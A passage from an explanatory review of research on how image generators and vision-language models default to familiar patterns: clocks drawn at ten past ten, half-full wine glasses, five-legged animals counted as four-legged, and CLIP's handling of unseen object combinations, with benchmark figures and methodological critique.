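A strong default does not by itself cause failure, though. Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but drew every time correctly when the prompt gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 and got no picture right from text. On a second platform, Higgsfield, only 2 of its 54 dials showed 10:10 when no time was given, and none of its 18 pictures was fully correct when the prompt gave the time in digits. Since Ideogram has no particular tendency to draw 10:10, its errors must come mainly from turning a time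 into hand positions. So how often a model draws 10:10 by default is a poor guide to whether it can draw a requested time.

Some pictures from a pilot study show the two problems together. In the pilot, Cazzaniga ran an earlier version of the digits prompt once on all 52 models. In six pictures, the model wrote the requested time, either in a small date window or where a numeral belonged, but left the hands at 10:10. One picture from Seedream 4 4K had "2:35", "6:50" and "11:20" in three small windows, and all three clocks showed 10:10.

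Cazzaniga suggests that in such cases the model understands the request but has only a weak mapping from the description to the drawing, and a strong bias about where the hands go. The pictures show that these models didn't ignore the digits, but not that they interpreted them as a time, because printing "2:35" only requires copying characters.

### How far to trust the clock readings

AI models often misread clocks. The two AI readers put 96% of the dials in the same category, but they could share a mistake, and Cazzaniga has not yet had people check a sample of the dials on which they agreed. If both readers tended to misread other times as 10:10, the share of dials counted as 10:10 would be too high. That bias could not easily produce the large gaps between image models, since the same readers found only correct times in dozens of pictures.

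Nine pictures per model and request are enough to distinguish a score of 0 from 9, but not 4 from 6. The repeat on Higgsfield, with 18 pictures for each of the same 12 models, averaged 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the reference, close to the 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific. This agreement makes a fluke of one platform unlikely, but the repeat tested no new models. Neither platform discloses whether it rewrites prompts before they reach a model.

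The reference dial also changed more than the angles. Some models copied its flat, simple look, and a simpler clock may be easier to draw or read. Cazzaniga proposes using the same diagram without hands as a control. The study also doesn't examine any training data, so the link between advertisements and the ten-past-ten default remains a plausible guess.

### Giving a model the angles instead of the words

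If the weak point is the step from text to angles, giving a model the angles directly might help. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. They first tested four older models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1). Each drew 960 clocks, covering every quarter hour in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% had both hands within 6° of the requested position. Two hands placed at random would both fall that close about 0.1% of the time, so the written time had almost no effect.

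When the requested time varied, all four models in the researchers' published comparison drew 10:10 more often than any other time. It appeared on 26.2% of the readable clocks from Flux.1, 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 47.0% from Google's Nano Banana and 48.0% from Flux.2.

Their method turns a time of h hours and m minutes into two angles, measured clockwise from 12:

θ_hour = 360° × ((h mod 12) + m/60) / 12 and θ_minute = 360° × m/60

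At 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. The system represents each angle by its sine and cosine, because 359° and 0° are far apart as plain numbers even though they describe almost the same position. A small network converts these four values into two tokens, one for each hand, which replace the words for the time in the prompt. The researchers trained this network, along with a small set of added weights in Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 pictures of clocks. For much of the training, they restricted each token's influence to the part of the picture that contained its hand.

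| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with | Both hands within 6° (range over three automatic readers) |
|---|---|
| The time in the prompt | 0.4–0.9% |
| The hand positions in words | 0.3–0.8% |
| The time in the prompt, after training on the new clocks | 0.2–0.7% |
| Angle tokens, after training on the new clocks | 63.1–77.7% |

People who read 100 of the new system's clocks put its accuracy at 75.3%.

The third row matters most for the question of defaults. The training clocks covered 712 of the 720 possible minutes, and times around 10:10 were less common than average. Training on them with ordinary prompts had no effect, so seeing too few clocks at other times was not the model's only problem. However, a few thousand pictures are very few compared with the model's original training data, and a much larger balanced set might still work.

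The angle tokens alone were not enough either. When Güzelant and colleagues removed the restriction on where each token could act, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 9.4% according to one reader. The model has to learn both the angle and which hand it belongs to. A further training stage that penalised swapped hands added 5 to 12 points.

The clock results are not a clean test of composition, because nearly every time in the test also appears in the training pictures. The same paper's work on fractions comes closer to one. Asked for 40% of a pizza or a pie, the original models often drew a whole one or a conventional slice. About 20% of their pictures were within 0.10 of the requested fraction, which is higher than the rate for clocks but no better than a model would do by always drawing half. With angle tokens, accuracy was 89.5% on the kinds of object used in training, 88.8% on new kinds and 84.9%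 on fractions the researchers had held out of training. Given the angle as a separate input, the model can apparently combine it with objects it has never seen cut that way. However, the researchers had to supply that input by hand, in a form that works only for circles.

### The full wine glass

The full wine glass became a popular challenge on Reddit while ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3 to make images. People asked for a glass filled to the brim and got an ordinary half-full one. On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o, and Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* soon reported that a Reddit user had found it could draw the full glass.

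A week later, in Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, the computer scientist David Reid treated the picture as a sign of a shift from pattern recognition to something like reasoning, with a grasp of "fullness" as an abstract idea. The most detailed account, Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, is more cautious. This July 2025 blog post, from a company that sells human feedback, describes GPT-4o's glasses as almost full and only sometimes full to the brim. Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed, and changing the wording to "filled to the brim" made no difference. GPT-4o also misjudged pictures of wine glasses, in one comparison describing both as full when they weren't, which is hard to reconcile with a general grasp of fullness.

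OpenAI could have reached its result by training on images of full glasses. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) doesn't mention this. It attributes the improvement to learning from images and text together, followed by "aggressive post-training", but doesn't describe what the post-training contained. It also reports that the model can handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, where other systems struggle with five to eight. General progress seems the likelier explanation, mainly because the same generator also succeeded on most of the far less famous prompts that Davis retested. A little targeted data could still have helped with a prompt this famous.

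In Cazzaniga's tests with no time in the prompt, the older models that Magnific lists as GPT and GPT 1 HQ set all nine of their dials to 10:10, while GPT 1.5 set none to that time and GPT 2 set four. Better instruction-following can't explain this change, because the prompts gave no instruction about the time. If three pictures per model are enough to judge by, something must have changed the default time, perhaps new training data or hidden rewriting of the prompts.

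Rapidata's experiment shows how cheaply a developer could fix a model's output for a single prompt. The company had Stable Diffusion generate 12,800 pairs of wine glass pictures, asked people which picture in each pair was better, and trained the model towards their choices. The labels cost about $100. The glasses grew steadily fuller, although the company measured only which pictures people preferred and how natural they looked, not how many glasses were full.

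In another run, with a different training method, the model did fill the glass, but the liquid looked more like beer. Full glasses of beer are common in photographs, so the model seems to have borrowed that similar pattern to fill the glass and failed to depict wine as a result.

### Empty shelves and bare counters

Models can also fail at the opposite request, for something empty. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, give the example of models that were asked for a kitchen counter without any food and drew one covered in food. They suggest this happens because photographs of shelves and counters usually show them in use, and because captions name what is in a picture but seldom what is missing from it.

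Their benchmark has 200 prompts for empty objects or absent things, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each picture followed its prompt. Five open models scored between 19% and 38%. The researchers then had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw pictures for prompts about roughly 3,000 objects in empty states, kept the pictures that GPT-4o-mini accepted, and trained all five models on them. The models' scores rose to between 44% and 56%.

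Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 38% to 54% after training on its own best pictures. It must already have been able to draw many empty objects, and the training made it do so more often. Much of the gain depended on the wording of the training captions. With simple captions such as "an empty table", the model reached only 42%. It reached 54% after the researchers rewrote the captions in forms such as "a table without any bottles on it".

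These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same AI model chose the training pictures and graded the final ones, and half of the benchmark's prompts came from the process that produced the training prompts. On 214 prompts from an outside benchmark, the average gain was 8.2 points instead of 24.6.

It is also uncertain how much the default contributed to the failures. If it was the main obstacle, Stable Diffusion 1.5 should have done much better on full objects, such as a tumbler full of water, than on empty ones. GPT-4o-mini scored it at 40% on full objects and 38% on empty ones, but a second automatic measure gave 68% and 42%, which does fit the idea of a default. Neither comparison is exact, because the prompts describe different objects.

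To test whether the model had learned something general about emptiness, Chen and colleagues tried 100 objects that were not in the training set. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 13% to 20%. In their introduction, they claim an average gain of 24.6% on unseen objects across four models, but that figure matches the result on the main benchmark, and the table for unseen objects covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5. The seven-point gain is small and could be due to chance if the researchers generated only one image per object. However, the relative gain is about as large as on the main benchmark, and some of the new objects, such as a hawser reel, are hard to picture empty.

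## Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

A model that draws a clock showing the wrong time may have interpreted the request correctly and failed only at the drawing. Testing a model on reading pictures rules out that explanation, because a vision-language model shown a five-legged dog only has to write a number, and "five" is no harder to write than "four". Asking how many legs the dog has, where the default answer is four, works as a probe because dogs, legs and the number five are all common in training data, while pictures of five-legged dogs are very rare.

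A wrong answer is a case of retrieval only if the model recognises a dog and gives the usual number of legs even though it could have counted them. The model may instead be bad at counting.

### An extra leg, stripe or row

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark built from 464 pictures, each saved at three sizes. For the animals, one model listed 100 well-known species, and another, Gemini 2.0 Flash, drew each from the side and then added a leg. The researchers inspected the results and kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image models to alter logos, and wrote code to produce the flags, boards and other abstract pictures. The inspection mattered because Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five on its badge.

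They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

| Domain | Typical change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Logos | a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.1% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
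| Invented grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | two circles that really do differ in size | 50.9% |

Averaged over the seven domains, accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of answers were the default. The best model, o4-mini, reached only 20.3%. The illusion questions inflate the average, because they have yes-or-no answers and half of their pictures were unaltered. Accuracy in the other six domains averaged 11.4%.

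### Right answers that need no counting

All five models scored 100% on 66 ordinary pictures from every domain except the grids. Vo and colleagues rightly conclude that the models recognise the subjects. But the result doesn't show that they can count legs, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without looking at its legs. A model that recognised every animal but couldn't count at all would also get full marks on ordinary dogs and almost none on five-legged ones.

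The wrong answers are more informative, so researchers record how often a model gives the default answer. On the altered animals, 94% of the models' wrong answers were the usual number of legs. But VLMBias changes most counts by only one, so a model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will also answer "four". Some of these answers may therefore be ordinary miscounts.

A later benchmark, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate the two. The team first posted it in May 2026 and has since added newer models. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each showing the same subject with the usual number of some part and with an altered number, such as a parrot with two legs and then with four. Most of the counts are small, and the models choose from four options. Twenty-five people also answered each question, and the majority was right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures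 and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the altered pictures are clear enough to count.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the default answer on 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong answer on 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the default. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the default a third of the time.

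Pictures with parts removed provide another check. A model that overlooks a leg should say that a three-legged dog has two, which is further from the usual four. But models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. Overlooking parts can't explain that difference. The wording of the questions may explain a little of it, because asking how many tails a cat has suggests that it has at least one.

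A rough calculation shows how the two causes might combine. Suppose a model recalls the usual number on a fraction d of pictures and counts on the rest, with accuracy c. Then:

accuracy on altered pictures = (1 − d) × c

accuracy on ordinary pictures = d + (1 − d) × c

If all the default answers on altered pictures came from recall, d would be 0.391, and c, the share of correct answers when the models count, would be 0.495 / 0.609, or about 0.81. The second formula then predicts 88.6% on ordinary pictures, not far from the measured 91.6%. This estimate of c is probably a little high, since some of the default answers must be miscounts.

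Weak counting does contribute to the errors on altered pictures. Accuracy on these pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline, as one would expect if the models were recalling those numbers instead of counting.

### Newer models

*CounterCount* includes two commercial models from the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Both commercial models did worse on altered pictures than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), which a ranking based on ordinary pictures would not have shown.

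These scores come from models with reasoning turned off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not try this with the commercial models, which might gain more.

VLMBias and *CounterCount* use different pictures and questions, so the rise from 17% on the first to about 50% on the second does not measure progress. Scores were low when *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on VLMBias pictures from four domains (animals, logos, flags and game boards). The models averaged 11.6%, and GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the original test, scored 20.2%.

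### Backgrounds and invented patterns

If recognising the subject triggers the default answer, making the subject harder to recognise should improve accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of default answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. If these figures are taken at face value, other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. Many of the answers that no longer followed the default were still wrong, as one would expect if the models had a weak ability to count that a strong default had been hiding.

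Removing the background also isolates the things to be counted, which may make them easier to see. *CounterCount* instead keeps the counted parts sharp and blurs everything else, including the rest of the animal. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The researchers note that blurring can't fully hide the subject, because a leg or a feather often identifies the animal.

Closer views did not help with counting in a third test. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which sorts answers into correct, default and other. On its altered counting pictures, eight models gave the default 77.9% of the time. Adding a zoomed-in panel lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points, and the other views tested did worse. But the prompts reminded the models of the usual fact before asking the question, so the benchmark measures how well they resist a strong suggestion,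 and its default rate is not comparable with rates from neutral questions.

The invented grids in VLMBias test whether the default has to come from training. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells per side, and the number of dots or tally marks in a cell increases towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, and the model has to count the marks in that cell. No such grid existed before the test, yet 43.5% of the answers matched the number that would have fit the pattern.

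Models can therefore pick up an expectation from the picture itself, and that expectation can override a detail. This complicates the case for retrieval, because an answer that matches the expected number need not come from memory. But a picture of one five-legged dog contains no row of four-legged dogs to copy, so the number four has to come from what the model learned in training. The grids also lack a test on ordinary cells, so the results don't show how well the models could count such small marks.

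### Longer reasoning and more attention

When Vo and colleagues grouped answers by how much reasoning preceded them, accuracy rose with more reasoning to about 40%, then fell, while the share of default answers kept falling. Very long reasoning seems to replace default answers with other mistakes. But the researchers did not control how long the models reasoned, and models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them. The model o3 did no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

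Instructions improved the models' accuracy only slightly. Telling them to rely only on the image raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. On *CounterCount*, a warning that some pictures had been altered raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored about 97.5% with or without the warning.

Alzahrani and colleagues then measured how much attention the models gave to the parts they had to count. In one of the two models they examined, Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. To test whether this mattered, they increased the attention directly. A model computes a score z for each patch of the picture and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. Adding log α to the score of a patch,

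z′ = z + log α,

therefore multiplies its weight by α before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The researchers set α to 2 or 3 for the patches that showed the counted parts, and in some versions hid the rest of the picture from the selected parts of the network.

Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, and the rate of default answers fell by 4.0 points. The change adds no information to the picture, so the models must already have had some evidence they weren't using. But this gain is a small part of a gap of more than 40 points, and it is optimistic because the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model.

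Vo and colleagues looked for unused evidence differently, by training a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The whole model was 49.7% accurate, no better than guessing, and called 99.4% of the five-legged animals four-legged. A classifier trained on the last layer of its language model reached 89.1%, so the difference between the two kinds of image was still detectable there.

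The conclusion that this model detects five legs but still answers four is weakened by two problems. An image model had added the fifth legs, and the classifier may have learned to detect traces of that editing. The model was also poor at telling four plain rectangles from five (65.5%). Rectangles are a useful control because they have no default number, and this result suggests that the model both counts badly and relies on the default for legs.

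### Renaming and disguising the subject

The default could be tied to the subject's name as well as its appearance. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change. They conclude that the bias must come from the visual side. A safer reading is that the picture is enough to trigger the bias, since the language model could still store the fact that parrots have two legs. But when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%.

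Alam tried disguising the VLMBias pictures by turning them upside down. Alam also tried disguising the question by asking the model to report each visible leg as an "ITEM" and then say how many ITEMs there were.

| Version | Animals: correct | Animals: default | Four domains: correct | Four domains: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6% | 93.2% | 11.6% | 76.7% |
| Upside down | 5.7% | 88.9% | 13.3% | 70.9% |
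| Legs renamed ITEMs | 8.5% | 83.8% | 15.0% | 69.5% |
| Both | 22.2% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 58.9% |

On the animals, the two changes added 2.1 and 4.9 points separately but 18.6 points together. Perhaps either familiar cue is enough to prompt the usual number, so the changes help much only when they remove both. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 39.9%. Turning a picture upside down doesn't make its legs easier to count, so GPT-5.2 must have been able to count the legs in many of the pictures it had got wrong before. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a default answer can override an ability the model has.

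But the new question also drops the word "animal" and asks for "visible" legs, and either change might have helped. GPT-4.1 got worse on the animals with both disguises, and two thirds of all answers about animals were still the default.

Alam also trained two small Qwen models on worked examples of counting the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the altered VLMBias animals rose from 0% to 34.6% and 21.8%, but they improved much less, and less consistently, on the other subjects. The training seems to have made the models less likely to assume the usual number of legs, without teaching them a general habit of counting before they answer.

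### The same board under the opposite rule

Alam's own benchmark, VLM-Fix, uses finished boards from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes instead of strange pictures, and asks who won or who lost. The prompt states either the standard rule or its inverse, under which, for example, three in a row loses. The boards are identical under both rules, so trouble reading them can't explain a difference in accuracy between the two.

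With the usual words, 14 models averaged 67.1% under the standard rule and 52.5% under the inverse, where guessing would get 50%. Some did worse than guessing. Molmo2-4B, for example, scored 34.1% under the inverse rule, so it usually answered as if the standard rule still held.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the nonsense words KAP and POM. Another version of the prompt kept the nonsense words but defined one as a favourable outcome and the other as an unfavourable one.

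| Outcome words | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Standard, with chain of thought | Inverse, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Nonsense words | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Nonsense words, explained | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

The gap nearly disappeared with the nonsense words, but most of it returned when the prompt explained them. The models could therefore apply the inverse rule about as well as the standard one, as long as nothing in the prompt linked three in a row with a good result. Chain of thought made the models more accurate under both rules but did not remove the gap. The gap also remained when Alam typed the boards out as text instead of showing pictures, with the models scoring 69.2% under the standard rule and 58.6% under the inverse.

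## Object pairs that never occur together in the training data

Five-legged dogs must be very rare in the training data of models such as GPT-5.2, but nobody outside the companies that train them can check. OpenAI never released the training data for its own CLIP either, but other groups have trained CLIP models on public collections of captioned pictures, and anyone can search those collections to find which pairs of objects never occur together.

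CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the similarity between a picture's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the two match. Training on batches of captioned pictures adjusts CLIP's weights so that each picture's vector ends up closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. The trained model can then identify the main object in a picture by comparing the picture with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a rifle". It can also search a collection for the picture that best fits a caption, or for the caption that best fits a picture. Researchers call this search retrieval, but the term only means finding the right test item, which a model could do by composition. Because CLIP only scores matches, its failures can't come from poor drawing, as an image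 generator's can.

### From single objects to combinations

Researchers began by counting single objects. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 models, including CLIP models and image generators. They counted a training example only if its caption contained the word for the concept and an automatic tagger found the concept in the picture. CLIP's performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time the concept's count grew tenfold, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The trend held after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test items, so close copies of the test items can't explain it.

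A list of 945 nouns yields about 446,000 pairs and 140 million triples, so no collection could be large enough if a model needed separate examples of every combination. A model that composes could handle these combinations without further data once it had enough examples of each noun.

### Captions with a joint frequency of zero

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP works this way. They used two standard sets of captioned photographs, one with 1,000 pictures from Flickr and one with 5,000 from a collection called COCO. Using 945 nouns from the captions, they listed the objects in each test item and looked them up in the training data of the particular CLIP model they were testing. An item counted as an unseen combination if

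f(o) > 0 for every object o in the item, and f(o₁ and o₂ and … and oₙ) = 0.

Here f(o) is the number of training examples that contain object o, and the second expression is the joint frequency, the number that contain all the item's objects. As in the earlier study, an object counted as present only if it appeared in both the caption and the tags.

To predict success, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of the separate frequencies:

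f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a caption mentions a dog and an accordion, and the training data contain 1,000,000 examples of dogs and 100 of accordions. The geometric mean of these counts is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 examples each. An ordinary average would be about 500,000, which would not reflect how rare accordions are. Adding 900 accordion examples would raise the geometric mean to about 32,000, while the same increase from dogs alone would take nine million more examples.

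The multiplication follows from the product rule, which assumes that the model recognises each object independently. Wiedemer and colleagues compare this to a simple search engine that finds all the pictures with a dog and then keeps those with an accordion, ignoring how the two interact.

CLIP did about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones when searching for the picture that matched a caption, and slightly worse on unseen ones when searching for the caption that matched a picture. The geometric mean predicted success in both directions, across different network designs and training sets of 3 million to 400 million examples, including one made entirely of synthetic pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and that the rarest object in a combination limits success.

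The claim about the rarest object rests partly on the choice of formula, because a geometric mean assumes that a shortage of one object lowers the score for the pair. The geometric mean also follows the product rule only loosely. Suppose a model's success rate on an object is zero at one example and rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in examples. With 1,000,000 examples of dogs and 100 of accordions, it would get dogs right 90% of the time, accordions 30%, and both together 27%. Two objects with 10,000 examples each have the same geometric mean, but the model would get each right 60% of the time and both together 36%.

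The near-equal scores may also hide CLIP's difficulty with unseen combinations. A caption that names many objects is more likely to be an unseen combination, but it also gives the model more clues. An odd combination is distinctive too, since perhaps only one picture in the test set contains both a dog and an accordion. The comparison does not match the two groups for number of objects, so CLIP could be worse at interpreting unseen combinations and still find them as easily.

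### Co-occurrence relative to chance

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, by Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Qu and Xie measured word co-occurrence with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which here is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words appear in the same caption and how often they would by chance.

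If dogs appear in 1% of captions and accordions in 2%, they would appear together by chance in 0.02%. A pair that occurs together exactly that often has a PMI of zero. If it occurs ten times as often, its PMI is log 10, or about 2.3, and if it occurs a tenth as often, its PMI is about −2.3. Comparing with chance removes most of the effect of each word's frequency. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Qu and Xie added one to every pair's count to handle pairs that never occur together.

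They computed PMI for pairs drawn from the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M. They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word names a class in ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 kinds of object. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator made a picture from the caption, and CLIP classified the ImageNet object in the picture. CLIP correctly labelled a music speaker with a cable around its base, but it labelled a music speaker with butter melting onto it as a joystick.

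Accuracy rose steadily with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The high correlation shows that the trend is regular, but the 14-point gap better measures its size. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger CLIP models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest of four to 13.4 in the largest.

The image generator could have caused part of the gap by drawing unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie therefore pasted a small picture of a second object into real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of the original. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Further training on such edited photographs cut the gap to one point on new edited photographs, but made almost no difference on the generated images. The training may have taught CLIP to ignore pasted objects without making it better at recognising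 objects in unusual pairs.

A high score on familiar pairs is not necessarily a fault, since a cable is reasonable evidence that the box beside it is a speaker. It becomes a fault when the model gives such evidence more weight than the object itself. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP's features place a picture of a cow and a doughnut closer to the text "pig and doughnut". The paper suggests that pigs and doughnuts "probably" appear together more often in training, but gives no count for the pair.

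### Models built on CLIP

Qu and Xie then tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model that uses CLIP to process pictures. They trained one version with a CLIP model that had learned from LAION-400M. The other was an existing version with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private. For each question about a picture, they averaged the PMI of all word pairs in the question and its correct answer.

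| Model and test | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP, questions about text in pictures | 0.70 | 15 points |
| LAION CLIP, open questions | 0.62 | 15 points |
| LAION CLIP, yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 4 points |
| OpenAI CLIP, questions about text in pictures | 0.76 | 10 points |
| OpenAI CLIP, open questions | 0.73 | 13 points |

Qu and Xie attribute these gaps to CLIP. But their measure includes the answer, which a language model can often guess from the question alone. For example, it can answer "yellow" when asked what colour a banana is, even without the picture. Captions and ordinary text probably share many of these associations, so LLaVA's language model could produce the same pattern even with a perfect picture encoder. Testing the model without the pictures would help separate the two causes. Qu and Xie did find one bias of this kind.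 When "yes" was the right answer, LLaVA gave it more often if the words in the question had a high PMI.

Researchers can make similar counts for language models whose training text is public. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts how often words appear in the same sentence in OLMo 2's training text, and compares the counts with the verb tenses that the model associates with different years. The comparison examines how familiar associations shape an answer, but it doesn't show what the model does with pairs it has never seen.

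### Why the two results are compatible

Wiedemer and colleagues asked whether a combination had ever occurred, while Qu and Xie asked whether it occurred less often than chance would predict. A pair can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Suppose a collection of 400 million examples contains a million with dogs and 100 with accordions. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.25 examples on average, so a joint frequency of zero would be unsurprising. Two objects with a million examples each would occur together in 2,500 examples by chance. If they occur together in only 25, their PMI is about −4.6, even though the pair does appear in the data.

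The test pictures differ in the same way. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, so a photographer had come across every unseen combination, and many probably paired ordinary objects that appear together slightly too rarely to have done so in the training data. Qu and Xie deliberately looked for unusual pairs, such as butter and a speaker. The tasks differ too. A model searching for the right photograph can use every object in the caption, so it may succeed even if it misses one. A model choosing one object name out of 1,000 has no such help, and an unusual second object can only make the task harder.

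Noisy labels are another reason to interpret the near-equal scores cautiously. An item counted as unseen unless a single training example had all of its objects in both the picture and the caption. A street photograph with a person, a dog, a bench and a bicycle could therefore count as unseen even if every pair and trio of those objects had appeared together in the training data. Depending on the training set, between 17% and 44% of the items counted as unseen when CLIP searched for pictures, but between 89% and 98% did when it searched for captions. Wiedemer and colleagues explain that pictures contain many background objects that captions mention only sometimes.

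Captions on the web make this worse because they are short and often loosely related to the picture. *DOS* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that over 63% of training captions contain fewer than three noun phrases. Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between picture and caption in 5% of LAION-400M and 36% of YFCC-15M. If most of the "unseen" combinations in the caption search were partly familiar, similar scores on seen and unseen items are weak evidence about composition. The picture search gives better evidence because it separates seen from unseen combinations more cleanly.

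Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can recognise many objects in pairs absent from its training data, since its accuracy on the least likely pairs was lower but did not collapse. It also relies on familiar pairings, and its accuracy falls by 10 to 14 points without them. Neither pure composition from independent parts nor retrieval of whole scenes predicts both results.

### Whether a list of objects is enough

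A model may be able to find the right photograph without combining the objects. If it reduced "a dog chases a man" to a list containing "dog", "man" and "chase", it would rank a picture of a man chasing a dog just as highly as the correct one. It could still choose correctly, because the test set is unlikely to contain such a picture.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with photographs from the same two sources, Flickr and COCO. They shuffled all the words in every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the". CLIP ranked the right picture in its top five for 83.5% of the original Flickr captions and 69.4% of the shuffled ones. On COCO, the figure fell from 55.7% to 42.2%. The drop suggests that word order helps a little or that scrambled text is harder for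 the model to process, but CLIP kept most of its score without the original word order.

The same researchers then asked CLIP to choose between two captions that differed only in how the parts were combined. One test swapped the two things in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another swapped the descriptions of two things, so that a crouched cat beside an open door became an open cat beside a crouched door. Guessing would score 50%. They also trained CLIP further on COCO, once normally and once with similar pictures and swapped captions as wrong answers.

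| Model | Relations | Descriptions | Right COCO picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 30% |
| CLIP, ordinary further training | 63% | 65% | 42% |
| CLIP, further training with swapped captions | 81% | 71% | 41% |

Ordinary training improved the search by 12 points and barely helped with relations. Adding swapped captions raised the relations score by another 18 points but did not improve the search. So a search score is very weak evidence of whether a model knows who is doing what to whom. Even the 81% may be inflated, because a text network could learn to reject implausible sentences, such as one about grass eating horses, without using the picture.

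Wiedemer and colleagues test whether CLIP recognises known objects in a new combination. A model that composes must be able to do this, but the test doesn't measure whether the model joins the objects correctly. They considered only objects, and they expect that matching several objects with their own attributes may follow less predictable patterns.

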